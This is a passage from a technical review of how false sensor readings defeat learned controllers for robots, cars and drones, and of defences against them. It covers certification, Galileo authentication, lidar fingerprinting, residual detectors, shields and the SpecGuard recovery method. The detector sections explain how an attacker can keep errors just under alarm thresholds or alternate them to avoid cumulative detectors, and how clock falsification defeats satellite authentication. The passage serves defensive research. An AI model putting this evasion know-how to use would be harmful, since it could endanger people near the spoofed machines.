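| Smoothness penalty, using maximum-cost readings | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training helped only moderately on CarCircle and appeared to make the policy worse on DroneRun. But the ordinary DroneRun policy is a misleading baseline, because random errors alone gave it a cost of about 129 at this bound. The test was also probably harsher than the training, since Liu and colleagues' published results use bounds of 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones.

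The two studies found different results for smoothness penalties. In Fan and colleagues' test, the version that uses maximum-cost readings almost eliminated the cost on CarCircle, but a policy trained with the same method had a cost of 91.1 under Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attack, whose bound was half as large. The demonstration-guided attack may be weak against this kind of policy. On DroneRun, the policy with the near-perfect result earned a normal reward of 553, less than half the ordinary policy's 1,137.

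A wider safety margin may protect a policy without robust training. Fan and colleagues also attacked CarRun policies trained with FOCOPS, one of the constrained algorithms, but not robustly trained. These policies drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less reward than the main test policy. They had no safety cost at bounds up to 0.10. At 0.20, their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster policy. An engineer could aim for a similar effect in an STL-guided controller by training it to stay 2.5 m from obstacles when the real rule requires 2 m, although these experiments did not test that.

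Robust training is still only a proposed defence against SVA. Jiang and colleagues recommend it, as do Fan and colleagues in their STL mining study, but neither group tested it. Resistance to the maximum-cost attack is encouraging because that attack usually caused more violations than the black-box SVA. But the evidence comes from constrained policies, and an STL-guided policy might respond differently.

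### How much margin can one false reading cost?

In the STL mining study, Fan and colleagues derive a limit on how much one false observation can change the safety score at the next step. They multiply three sensitivities:

1. An error of size δ in the observation changes the action by at most L · δ, where L is the sensitivity of the policy.
2. This change of action alters the next state by at most Lₛ · L · δ, where Lₛ is the sensitivity of the dynamics to the action.
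3. The altered state changes the safety score by at most K · Lₛ · L · δ, where K is the sensitivity of the score to the state.

For PointCircle, where a robot must stay between two walls, they estimate K as 1.0, Lₛ as 5.3894 and L as 0.6772. With an error of 0.1, this gives:

1.0 × 5.3894 × 0.6772 × 0.1 ≈ 0.365

They report a limit of 0.394, which allows for error in the inferred safety rule. If this limit held, a robot that would otherwise be 0.5 m from a wall at the next step would still be at least 0.1 m away after one false observation. Smoother policies help because, in the formula, halving L halves the possible loss.

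However, 10.9% of the 1,000 test samples exceeded the limit. Fan and colleagues attribute this to numerical approximations and consider the result strong support for their theory. But a true upper limit has no exceptions, so either at least one of the estimated sensitivities must have been too low or the model's assumptions did not hold. Sensitivities estimated from samples tend to be too low, since the policy may react more sharply at a point that nobody sampled.

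Fan and colleagues also report applying a perturbation of 0.03, although they calculate the limit for 0.1. With an error of 0.03, the limit would be about 0.14, below even the average change of 0.21 they measured. The 0.03 may apply to each reading and the 0.1 to the combined error across all of them, but they do not explain the difference.

Even a correct one-step limit would provide little assurance about a whole run. The walls are 2 m apart, so the robot's margin is never more than 1 m. If the possible losses added up, false observations at three of a run's 1,000 steps could use up that margin.

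### What a proof can cover

Formal certification replaces sampled estimates with a calculation that covers every observation within the bound. A common method passes ranges rather than single numbers through the network. If the reported distance is 2 m and the error is at most 0.15 m, the input is the range from 1.85 to 2.15 m. Each layer turns its input ranges into output ranges, and the last layer gives a range that must contain the action.

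The result is reliable but often too cautious. Suppose one part of a network calculates x + 1, another passes on x, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The answer is always 1, but for x between 1.85 and 2.15 the range method gives a range of 0.7 to 1.3, because it ignores that both parts received the same x. This excess width builds up from layer to layer.

A proof of safety also has to carry the range of actions through a model of the machine's dynamics and repeat the calculation for every time step, with wider ranges each time. A successful proof might show that a robot starting in a certain area stays clear of the obstacle for the next 50 steps, provided that errors are at most 0.05 and the robot moves as modelled.

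Dividing the starting area into smaller boxes makes the ranges tighter, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten divisions for each of cart-pole's four state variables give 10,000 boxes, and ten for each of PointGoal's 44 readings would give 10⁴⁴. Complete proofs are therefore most realistic for small networks, machines with few state variables, small errors and short runs.

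Leung and Pavone also consider it difficult to verify that a neural controller satisfies its STL formula for all inputs. Xu and colleagues write that verification methods for policies with a fixed list of actions are hard to extend to continuous control. In a video game, a proof only has to show that the policy still chooses the same button when its readings are false, but a robot's steering angle can change by any amount.

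General formulas avoid this calculation but can give useless answers. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the total cost of a run under attack, based on the policy's smoothness and the perturbation bound. With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a smoothness constant of 1 and a perturbation bound of 0.05, the formula gives an added cost of up to about 20,800, although the highest possible discounted cost is only 100. Reducing the figure to about 12 would require a smoothness constant of 0.01, meaning a policy that hardly reacts to its readings.

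### Large false readings

These results, whether from tests or proofs, apply only up to the chosen error. A certificate for errors of up to 0.05 m does not cover the earlier example of the hidden pedestrian, where the reported distance to the nearest person was wrong by 40 m. Extending the bound to an error of 40 m would not help, because with the sensitivities from PointCircle the possible loss of margin would be about 146 m, which is too large to rule anything out.

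Better training cannot solve this problem. If the attack makes the road with the hidden pedestrian produce exactly the same readings as an empty road, the policy has to respond to both in the same way, either braking on every empty road or driving into the pedestrian. A policy with memory might notice that a pedestrian has vanished, but not if the attacker hid the pedestrian from the start. To distinguish the two roads, the car needs information that the attacker has not falsified, such as a reading from another sensor.

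## Can the system detect that its sensor readings are false?

A system can detect false readings by comparing them with something the attacker has not falsified, such as a second sensor, a prediction or a code that depends on a secret key. These checks stop many simple attacks. But they can miss errors that are small or grow slowly, and researchers have defeated several of them in tests. The controller therefore needs a safety margin wide enough to cover any error the checks can miss.

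### Authenticated satellite signals

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has offered authenticated navigation messages since 24 July 2025. These messages contain the orbit and clock data that a receiver needs to calculate its position. EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations* (2025) explains that the service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), protects only receivers that implement its protocol. Every truck and bus newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have an OSNMA-capable tachograph, a device that records driving times. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), the service helps receivers recognise data that did not come from Galileo, but does not prevent spoofing.

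Each message comes with a short code, calculated from the message and a secret key. The satellites release the key about 30 seconds after the code, and the receiver then checks that the code matches the message. A forger does not have the key in time to calculate a valid code. But once the key is public, anyone can use it to forge a message dated before its release, so the receiver also has to check that the time in the signal agrees with its own clock, typically to within 30 seconds.

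Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defeated this check by also falsifying the clock (*Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*). Some receivers take their time from an internet server or a connected computer without authenticating it. A Septentrio receiver rejected old signals while its clock was correct, but accepted signals about 150 seconds old once the researchers set its clock back to match. A u-blox receiver accepted signals more than two days old. It also accepted forged signals for four positions the researchers chose, with altitude errors of at most 8 m.

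The forged signals worked consistently only up to 4 m from the receiver and failed from 7 m. Stronger equipment could extend this range, but the attacker would still need access to the clock. Wang and colleagues recommend a trusted time source and a ban on implausible backward jumps. A tighter time limit also helps, but requires more frequent calibration:

days between calibrations ≈ time limit / daily clock error

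A clock that drifts by 0.5 seconds a day stays within a 15-second limit for 30 days, but within a 5-second limit for only 10 days.

Position also depends on how long each signal takes to arrive, which OSNMA does not authenticate. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) explains that an attacker can retransmit genuine messages with altered timing and still pass the OSNMA check. Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service addresses this by encrypting a signal that receivers use to measure distance. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, users will download the code sequences for this signal in files encrypted with future OSNMA keys. A receiver can use a file only after the satellites have released its key.

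On 16 September 2026, receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from these encrypted signals for the first time. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* reports that validation will follow in 2027, before the service becomes operational. Jamming will remain a problem because a receiver cannot authenticate a signal it cannot receive. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) describes a Finnish paper in which strong jamming degraded OSNMA.

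### Lidar and radar that vary their own pulses

Firing a lidar's pulses at random times makes it much harder for an attacker to insert a precise false object, because the attacker no longer knows where the lidar is scanning. Sato and colleagues consider this protection effective against synchronised attacks, and Nagata and colleagues expect it to limit their own attack on localisation. But it does not stop an attacker from hiding real objects by flooding the lidar with pulses, which needs no synchronisation.

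With pulse fingerprinting, the lidar sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap between them and accepts only returning pairs with the expected gap. But if an attacker sends false pulses fast enough, some pairs will have the right gap by chance. The adaptive attack by Sato and colleagues removed at least 96% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high on all three commercial lidars they tested. A more complex pulse pattern would be harder to match, but sending twice as many pulses would double the laser's average power, which could harm people's eyes.

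*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) varies the strength of the pulses instead of adding more. For example, the lidar might send two pulses 300 nanoseconds apart, with strengths in the ratio 5 to 3. Both pulses travel the same path and weaken by the same factor, so a genuine reflection keeps this ratio. A false pair now has to match both the gap and the ratio.

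In a test with a pedestrian at 40 m, this method preserved 73% of the measurements under a flooding attack that otherwise left none. It rejected no genuine measurements when there was no attack. These results are promising but preliminary, because the researchers scanned an indoor scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, which does not show that the chip can do it live. They also did not test the adaptive attack, and stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a different defence.

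Filtering inside the sensor matters because later software has less information. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones once the lidar converts the returning light into a point cloud.

A radar can vary its signal by starting each chirp, a short sweep through a range of frequencies, at a random frequency. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) studies this as a way to keep radars from interfering with each other, so its results do not measure resistance to attack. The method helps only if the available band is wider than one chirp. It also fails against an attacker who receives the radar's signal, shifts its frequency slightly and sends it back, because the returned signal contains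 every random change.

### Signed messages inside the machine

An intruder can alter a correct reading before it reaches the controller. To let the controller detect this, the sensor can attach a message authentication code, which nobody without the secret key can calculate. If each message also contains a counter, the controller can reject old readings that an intruder replays, such as the steady tank level in the earlier example.

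Cars need protection against false sensor data because many of their computers share a network. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes an attacker who controls one connected computer and uses it to falsify camera data. According to the paper, AUTOSAR, a software standard for cars, includes a mechanism for authenticating messages and preventing replay.

Messages on CAN, a widely used vehicle network, are so short that they have little room for an authentication code. *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road* (2025) describes two common workarounds. The sender can split the data and code across several messages, which increases traffic, or authenticate a reading in a later message. With the second method, the controller must either wait or act on an unverified reading.

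*Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) points out that when several computers share one key, any of them can pose as the sensor if compromised. Stricter checks can also cause harm if they reject genuine messages, because a control loop may stop working correctly without its readings.

Signing protects the connection between sensor and controller, but a signed reading can still be false. If a laser makes a lidar measure a false distance, the lidar will sign it, and the malicious package on the Franka robot arm changed messages before the software signed them. Signing would help against an intruder on a plant's network, but not against someone who has taken over the level sensor itself.

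### How many sensors must agree?

Two sensors that measure the same distance can reveal that something is wrong, but not which of them to trust. With three, the controller can use the middle value. If two honest sensors report 4.9 m and 5.1 m, the middle value stays between these numbers whatever the third sensor reports. In general, if an attacker controls f sensors:

- f + 1 sensors can reveal a disagreement, because at least one is honest.
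- 2f + 1 sensors can outvote the attacker, because most are honest.

A majority vote needs five sensors in total to overrule two false ones. Because of measurement errors, even uncompromised sensors never agree exactly, so the controller has to tolerate small differences. An attacker can hide an error within that tolerance.

Sensors that share a weakness give no more protection against an attack on that weakness than a single sensor does. Three identical lidars on a car's roof may all be within reach of the same laser, and an intruder who controls the computer that collects readings from three level sensors can falsify all of them. A lidar and a camera are better because the attacker has to fool sensors that work by different physical processes. Two radars in different frequency bands are also better than two in the same band. But an attacker who can reach both sources can still make them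 agree on false readings, as Wang and colleagues did with the satellite signal and the receiver's clock.

How a controller responds when its sensors disagree also determines which attacks succeed. If a car brakes whenever either its camera or its lidar detects a pedestrian, an attacker has to fool both to hide someone, but only one to cause unnecessary braking. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect a pedestrian, fooling one is enough to hide someone. The first policy is usually preferable for a safety rule about collisions, although it makes unnecessary braking easier to cause.

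### Residual detectors

When there is no second sensor, the system can compare each reading with a prediction. The difference is the residual. The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold. A cumulative detector also catches smaller errors that persist. It adds up the residuals, subtracts a fixed allowance at each step and never lets the sum fall below zero:

Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + |residualₜ| − allowance )

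The alarm sounds when S exceeds the alarm level. With an allowance of 0.2 and an alarm level of 1.0, constant residuals give these sums:

| Step | Residual 0.5 | Residual 0.3 | Residual 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 (alarm) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 11 | – | 1.1 (alarm) | 0 |

A residual of 0.5 triggers the alarm at the fourth step, and a residual of 0.3 triggers it at the eleventh. A residual of 0.2 never triggers it, however long the residual lasts.

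A smaller allowance would catch more attacks but cause more false alarms. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) evaluates detectors by both false alarms and missed attacks. The trade-off is easiest to calculate for the simple threshold detector. Suppose a sensor takes ten readings a second and normal residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m.

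| Threshold | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 2 seconds |
| 0.3 m | 37 seconds |
| 0.4 m | 26 minutes |
| 0.5 m | 2 days |

A threshold of 0.2 m would cause too many false alarms to be useful in practice. At 0.5 m, false alarms are rare, but an attacker who can read the true value can choose each false reading so that the residual stays just below 0.5 m.

These residuals can add up to a much larger error if the prediction depends on earlier false readings. Suppose a robot predicts its next distance from the last reported distance and its own movement. If an attacker increases the error in the reported distance by 0.2 m at every step, the residual stays at 0.2 m, which the cumulative detector tolerates. The reported distance is wrong by 1 m after five steps and by 10 m after 50.

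A Kalman filter slows this process because it corrects its estimate by only part of each residual. If that part is a tenth, a residual of 0.2 m moves the estimate by 2 cm per step, so an error of 1 m takes 50 steps to build up, or five seconds at ten readings a second, and the detector still raises no alarm.

Predictions based on independent measurements are harder to corrupt. In the tank example, flow meters could expose a false level reading that drifted by 2 cm every 10 minutes. But if inaccuracies in the meters cause residuals of up to 3 cm, the allowance has to be at least that large, and the drift goes undetected. More accurate meters would then improve security, even without any security features.

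### Attackers who know the detector

A convincing evaluation would measure the detection rate, the delay and the false alarm rate against an attacker who adapts to the detector. The delay matters because damage can happen before the alarm. For example, the cumulative detector needs four steps to detect a residual of 0.5. At ten readings a second, that takes 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels almost 7 m.

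Jiang and colleagues did not test SVA in this way. If SVA's error switched between +0.15 and −0.15 at every step, a detector that predicts each reading from the previous one would compute residuals of 0.3. The cumulative detector above would raise an alarm at about the twelfth step. An attacker who knew the allowance could switch between +0.1 and −0.1 and never trigger it.

An attack can still do harm under such restrictions. The attack by Xu and colleagues limits how quickly the error can change, yet it did far more damage to the ordinary BallRun policy than the maximum-cost attack did. It was not tested against a detector either, and a detector might catch its later stages because its limit grows during the run.

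The best evidence on adaptive attackers concerns individual sensors. Wang and colleagues designed their attack around OSNMA's time check, and Sato and colleagues designed theirs around pulse fingerprinting. Both attacks succeeded, which is good reason to distrust a detector tested only against older attacks. But these studies measured attack success rates, which cannot be converted into detection rates or delays for a residual detector.

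Even a successful detector may need adjusting to its surroundings. Nagata and colleagues had difficulty choosing the best settings for their motion-sensor check on a route not known in advance.

*Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata* (2025) examines whether an attack changes the probabilities of observed events enough for the system to detect it. It considers a whole class of successful attack strategies instead of a single known one, which is closer to what a defender needs against an adaptive attacker. But the method models the machine as an automaton that moves between separate states, so it does not directly cover a neural network that steers continuously.

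### Why an STL monitor can report a false score

An STL monitor calculates the robustness value of a specification while the machine is running. *RTAMT* (2025) describes software that does this. When a rule refers to the future, such as "return to the centre within five seconds", the software rewrites it to refer only to past readings, so it waits until the five seconds are over before giving a result.

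The monitor calculates its score from the signal it receives, so a false signal produces a false score, as in the obstacle example. Running the monitor on a separate computer does not help if it uses the same readings. The monitor needs its own sensor, or its calculation must allow for possible errors in the readings.

Suppose other checks guarantee that an undetected distance error can never exceed 1 m. The true distance may then be 1 m less than the reported one, so the controller must keep the observed safety margin above 1 m:

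reported distance − 1 m > 2 m, so reported distance > 3 m

The 2 m rule becomes a 3 m rule, so a robot passing between two obstacles needs a gap of more than 6 m instead of 4 m. The controller also needs room to brake before the reported distance falls to 3 m, because the robot may then be only 2 m from the obstacle.

A limit on undetected sensor error needs a basis, such as a comparison with a second sensor. For example, a robot might raise an alarm whenever its lidar and radar differ by more than 0.7 m. If the radar is never wrong by more than 0.3 m, the lidar's undetected error cannot exceed 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 m. This limit no longer holds if an attacker can also falsify the radar readings. A residual detector may not provide such a limit, because small residuals can build up into an error of any size.

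The same adjustment can make the goal part of a specification impossible to satisfy. If the robot must come within 1 m of its target and the measured distance may be wrong by 1 m, even a reading of zero does not prove success. Engineers can usually accept this uncertainty, because failing to reach the goal is less dangerous than hitting someone.

### Scores that show the uncertainty

Some newer monitors report a range of scores instead of a single number. *pacSTL* (2025) builds on interval STL, which starts with a range for each uncertain reading and calculates the lowest and highest possible robustness values. For the 2 m rule and an error of up to 1 m, the results look like this:

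| Reported distance (m) | Possible true distance (m) | Range of safety values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.5 to 4.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | rule kept |
| 2.8 | 1.8 to 3.8 | −0.2 to 1.8 | undecided |
| 0.9 | 0 to 1.9 | −2 to −0.1 | rule broken |

The range for the second reading shows that the robot may already be too close, although an ordinary monitor would report a comfortable score of 0.8. For an "always" rule, the range-based monitor takes the minimum of the lower ends and the minimum of the upper ends over time, so a single undecided moment can leave the whole run undecided.

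For this simple rule, requiring the whole range to be positive is the same as using the 3 m rule. Ranges are more useful when a formula combines several readings. Suppose a car must always be at least 3.5 seconds from a collision, measured as distance divided by closing speed. At 20 m and 5 m/s, the time is 4 seconds and the rule appears to hold. But if the distance may be wrong by 1 m and the speed by 1 m/s, the true time lies between about 3.2 seconds (19/6) and 5.25 seconds (21/4), so the result is undecided.

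A range is reliable only if it contains the true value. *pacSTL* derives probabilistic bounds from data, but data recorded in normal operation may contain little information about errors that an attacker chooses. In the earlier example, where a laser hides the nearest person and the next one is 60 m away, a monitor that allows for a 1 m error would calculate a distance of 59 to 61 m and report that the rule holds.

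## What can keep the system safe once its readings are suspect?

When a system detects that its readings may be false, it can block dangerous actions, replace the suspect sensor's readings with estimates, or stop the machine. Blocking and estimating work only if the attacker has left some information intact. In simulation, a recovery controller called SpecGuard brought 92% of attacked drones and rovers to their destinations, but the attacker could falsify only one type of sensor at a time. An interlock with its own sensor can protect a machine even when false readings cause the policy to choose a dangerous action and its safety checks to allow it, although the interlock will sometimes stop the machine unnecessarily.

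### Overruling the policy

A shield is a component that checks each proposed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that builds a shield from a safety rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. The shield works with any policy, but its model has to show which actions are unsafe in which states.

A control barrier function h is a number that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the edge of the danger zone. In the obstacle example, it could be the distance minus 2 m. A filter then requires every action to meet this condition:

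h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

The constant γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.2, a robot with a margin of 1 m may lose at most 20 cm of it in the next step. The allowed loss shrinks as the robot nears the edge, so the robot never crosses it. If the policy's action would break the condition, the filter replaces it with the most similar action that meets the condition.

A third approach, the Simplex architecture, pairs the complex policy with a simple, verified backup controller. A monitor switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe.

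| Component | What it checks | Model it needs | Guarantee if the readings are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | whether an action can lead to a violation | which actions are unsafe in each state | allowed actions keep the rule, or keep the risk below a limit |
| Barrier function | how quickly the safety margin shrinks | how actions change the state | the machine stays in the safe region |
| Verified backup | whether the backup could still take over safely | the machine under the backup's control | the backup keeps the machine safe after the switch |

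All three fail in the obstacle example when the robot is 1.5 m from the obstacle and the sensor reports 2.5 m. Suppose the policy wants to move 10 cm closer. The shield predicts a distance of 2.4 m and allows the move, which takes the robot to 1.4 m. With γ at 0.2, the barrier function also allows it, because it lets the reported margin of 0.5 m shrink by 10 cm. Given the true margin of −0.5 m, the function would have made the robot back away by 10 cm. The monitor leaves the policy in charge, and even if the backup controller took over, it would receive the same false distance.

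*Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (Meng and Fan, 2023) adds a backup to an STL-trained controller. If the controller's predicted path would break the specification, the backup tries other action sequences and chooses the one with the highest robustness value. If none satisfies the whole specification, it looks for one that satisfies at least the safety part.

This backup is a search rather than a simple verified controller, and its guarantee can be weak. Suppose a single action ranges from −1 to 1, the program tries 10 values at each step, and a solution exists that tolerates errors of 0.1. Over 10 steps, Meng and Fan's formula guarantees only an 11% chance of finding that solution, and the full search would cover 10 billion sequences. The backup also starts from the same state estimate as the controller.

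### Allowing for several possible states

A shield can be more cautious if it considers every state the machine might be in. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, applied this to a simulated aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Their vision network returns a set of possible positions, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe for all of them. In the obstacle example, the robot could not move closer if the set contained both 1.5 m and 2.5 m.

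The set of possible positions contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but only for images like those used for calibration. An attacker can create images unlike them. If the set is large, there may also be no permitted action, in which case Scarbro and colleagues suggest ending autonomous control.

Even with perfect perception, their proven limit on the risk over a whole run grows with its length:

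risk over n steps ≤ 1 − (1 − risk allowed per action)ⁿ

If each action may carry a risk of 0.1%, the limit after 1,000 steps is 63%.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the history of readings as well. They estimate from labelled data how often the perception system makes each mistake, with a range for each rate, and the shield assumes the worst rates in those ranges. For example, suppose the shield thinks there is a 20% chance that an obstacle blocks the path, and the camera then reports a clear path. The camera does this in 95% of cases when the path is clear and in 2% to 6% when it is blocked. At the worst rate, the remaining chance of an obstacle is:

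0.2 × 0.06 / (0.2 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 1.6%

A shield that accepts a 2% risk would let the robot continue. But if an attacker makes the camera report a clear path every time, the report carries no information and the true risk is still 20%. The guarantee holds only while the error rates stay within the measured ranges, and spoofing pushes them outside. The guaranteed version was also too slow for the largest models in the study, and a faster, sampling-based version has no such guarantee.

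*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) makes an assumption better suited to attacks. The attacker can make sensors report any value, but can control only a limited number of them. The program finds every state consistent with the readings if at most that many sensors are false, and the filter applies the barrier condition to all of these states. If one sensor reports 1.5 m, another reports 2.5 m and either could be false, the robot has to behave safely at both distances.

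They tested this on a simulated vehicle with eight sensors, two for each of its four position and speed values. The attacker falsified three sensors, and the program could not distinguish the true state from three false ones. The filter still kept the vehicle within its limits because it enforced those limits for all four possible states.

The method requires a linear model, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and a correct upper limit on the number of false sensors. Its basic form also checks every combination of sensors that might be accurate. There are 56 combinations in this test, but 38,760 for 20 sensors of which six may be false. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) reduces this work by splitting the estimation problem into parts. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor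 Faults* (2024) instead assumes that the possible attack patterns are known, but not which one has occurred.

Lidar adds another difficulty because it measures the surroundings as well as the machine's position. According to *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (2022), most earlier work on safe control with false data covered only sensors that measure the machine itself.

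### How much time is there to recover?

To recover, the system usually first isolates the suspect sensor, then estimates its own state from the remaining sensors or a model, and steers to a safe condition before the estimate becomes too uncertain.

Suppose a robot is driving towards an obstacle at 2 m/s when an attacker starts falsifying its distance readings. The cumulative detector from the earlier example raises an alarm after 0.4 seconds.

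| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the attack | 0.4 s | 0.8 m |
| Switching to the brakes | 0.1 s | 0.2 m |
| Braking at 2 m/s² | 1.0 s | 1.0 m |
| Total | 1.5 s | 2.0 m |

To stay 2 m from the obstacle, the robot has to be at least 4 m away when the attack starts. If the detector takes 5 seconds to catch the attack because the error grows slowly, this distance rises to 13.2 m.

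A drone that loses its satellite position also has to deal with a growing error in its position estimate. Suppose it calculates its position from an accelerometer that is wrong by 0.1 m/s². The position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.1 × t², or 5 m after 10 seconds. If the nearest building is 5 m away, the drone has to land within 10 seconds of its last trustworthy position. Detection takes 2 seconds, which leaves 8 for the descent, so from a height of 20 m it has to descend at 2.5 m/s or faster. If detection took 6 seconds, it would have to descend at 5 m/s or faster and could crash.

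*A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) turns this kind of budget into a design rule for systems with many parts. It assumes that the system keeps a fixed safety margin before an attack, then calculates how quickly each part must recover for the whole system to stay safe. In the robot example, the margin would be 2 m, the difference between the 4 m starting distance and the 2 m limit.

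The route to safety also matters, because a drone that flies home through the area where an attacker is transmitting may lose track of its position again. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) looks for recovery paths that avoid exposing the system to further attacks. If an unexpected event pushes the system off its path, there must be another such path from the new state. The method deals with false commands to actuators, but the same requirement would make sense for false sensor readings.

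### SpecGuard

In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) used STL specifications to train a recovery policy for drones and rovers. They translated 12 rules from common autopilot software into STL, including rules to stay more than 5 m from obstacles, above a minimum height and inside a permitted area. The reward is the sum of the scores for each rule. SpecGuard is therefore close to an STL-guided controller as defined here, and it provides rare evidence of how such a controller behaves on real machines when its readings are false.

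When a separate detector raises an alarm, SpecGuard replaces the suspect sensor's values with estimates from a model and states recorded before the alarm. The recovery policy then steers the vehicle until the attack ends. This policy trained first without attacks, then against a second learning agent that controlled the timing and strength of the attacks. The estimates keep the remaining errors small enough for this training to be practical.

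Dash and colleagues also tried using the policy as the main controller all the time. This needed about 20 hours of training instead of five, and recovery took three times as long, so they used the backup version in the remaining tests.

The attacks targeted the satellite receiver, optical flow camera, gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer or barometer. Some immediately caused large errors, such as a position error of up to 50 m, while others increased the error slowly to avoid detection. The researchers used software to insert all the errors. Their simulations covered a quadcopter and a rover in ten types of surroundings.

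The table compares SpecGuard with five earlier methods under slow attacks, over 1,200 missions per method. A recovery counts as successful if the vehicle comes within 5 m of its final waypoint. The violation figure is the share of the attacks' intended violations that occurred.

| Method | How it recovers | Specification violations | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | predicts the readings, keeps the original controller | 81% | 35% |
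| FTC | uses a learned policy to correct the commands | 90% | 17% |
| PID-Piper | switches to a special recovery controller | 70% | 39.8% |
| UnRocker | filters the readings, keeps the original controller | 86% | 17% |
| DeLorean | replaces suspect readings, keeps the original controller | 69.5% | 43% |
| SpecGuard | replaces suspect readings and uses its own policy | 14.8% | 90.4% |

Under sudden attacks, SpecGuard recovered in 92.1% of missions and the earlier methods in 37.5% to 46%. Comparing rule violations gives SpecGuard an advantage, because the other methods were not designed to follow these rules. The collisions are more convincing evidence. At least 81% of the earlier methods' failed recoveries under sudden attacks ended in a collision, while SpecGuard had no collisions.

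Both parts of SpecGuard are necessary. The violation figure was 60.4% when the original controller replaced the recovery policy, and 67.9% when the recovery policy was trained without the estimates.

On real hardware, Dash and colleagues ran 20 missions with a Tarot drone and 20 with an Aion rover. The drone recovered in 90% of its missions and the rover in all of them, and neither crashed. In one test, false gyroscope readings made the rover turn into an obstacle within 5 seconds when it ran without SpecGuard, but it kept driving straight with SpecGuard on. The results are encouraging, but 40 missions without a crash are still compatible with a true crash rate of about 7%.

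The results for individual sensors are harder to interpret. Dash and colleagues report violation figures of at most 3.33% for any one sensor, and these cannot average to the overall 13.5% for sudden attacks. The individual figures may be shares of all missions rather than of the missions in which that sensor was attacked. If so, and if the six targets were attacked equally often, the worst sensor would have a violation rate of about 20%.

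SpecGuard was also tested only against limited attacks. The tests excluded lidar spoofing, so they do not show what would happen if an obstacle's distance were false. Attacking the satellite receiver and gyroscope together raised the violation figure to 24%. The errors were constant or changed gradually, whereas SVA chooses each error to exploit the policy's reactions. The recorded states are also trustworthy only if the detector raises the alarm before a slow attack corrupts them, and the study did not measure the detector's performance.

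### Returning to the rule and staying there

The robustness value of an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that backs out of the forbidden zone after a second can score the same as one that stays there. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) introduced two measures to distinguish these cases. Recoverability is how soon the system satisfies its rule again, and durability is how long it then keeps satisfying it.

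Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a controller that plans for both. In one simulation, a car starts outside its lane at 36 km/h. It should return within 1.8 seconds and then stay in the lane for at least 2.5 seconds. The planner found three paths:

| Path | Returns after | Then stays for |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.0 s | 4.0 s, until the end of the simulation |
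| Intermediate | 1.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Aggressive | 1.6 s | 0.2 s |

None of the three paths meets both requirements, and the method ranks them as equally resilient. Most drivers would prefer the cautious path, which misses its deadline by 0.2 seconds, to one that leaves the lane again almost immediately. Engineers therefore still have to specify which measure the controller should prioritize.

The controller also depends on having the car's correct current state. It was designed to handle disturbances that push a car out of its lane, so a false position would make it plan a return from the wrong place. Planning each decision took 78 milliseconds for the car, within its 0.1-second time step, but 11.5 seconds for a more complex delivery task with the same time step.

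The two measures are useful for judging other recovery methods if testers calculate them from the machine's true movements. Dash and colleagues started timing SpecGuard's recovery at the alarm, which leaves out the detection delay. Recoverability would include that delay if the violation began before the alarm.

### Where is it safe to end up?

The right end state depends on the machine.

| Machine | End state | What it needs to get there | What can go wrong |
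|---|---|---|---|
| Car | standstill | working brakes and enough free road | another vehicle hits it, or it stops on a railway crossing |
| Drone | on the ground | height, orientation and a clear landing place | it lands on people or in traffic |
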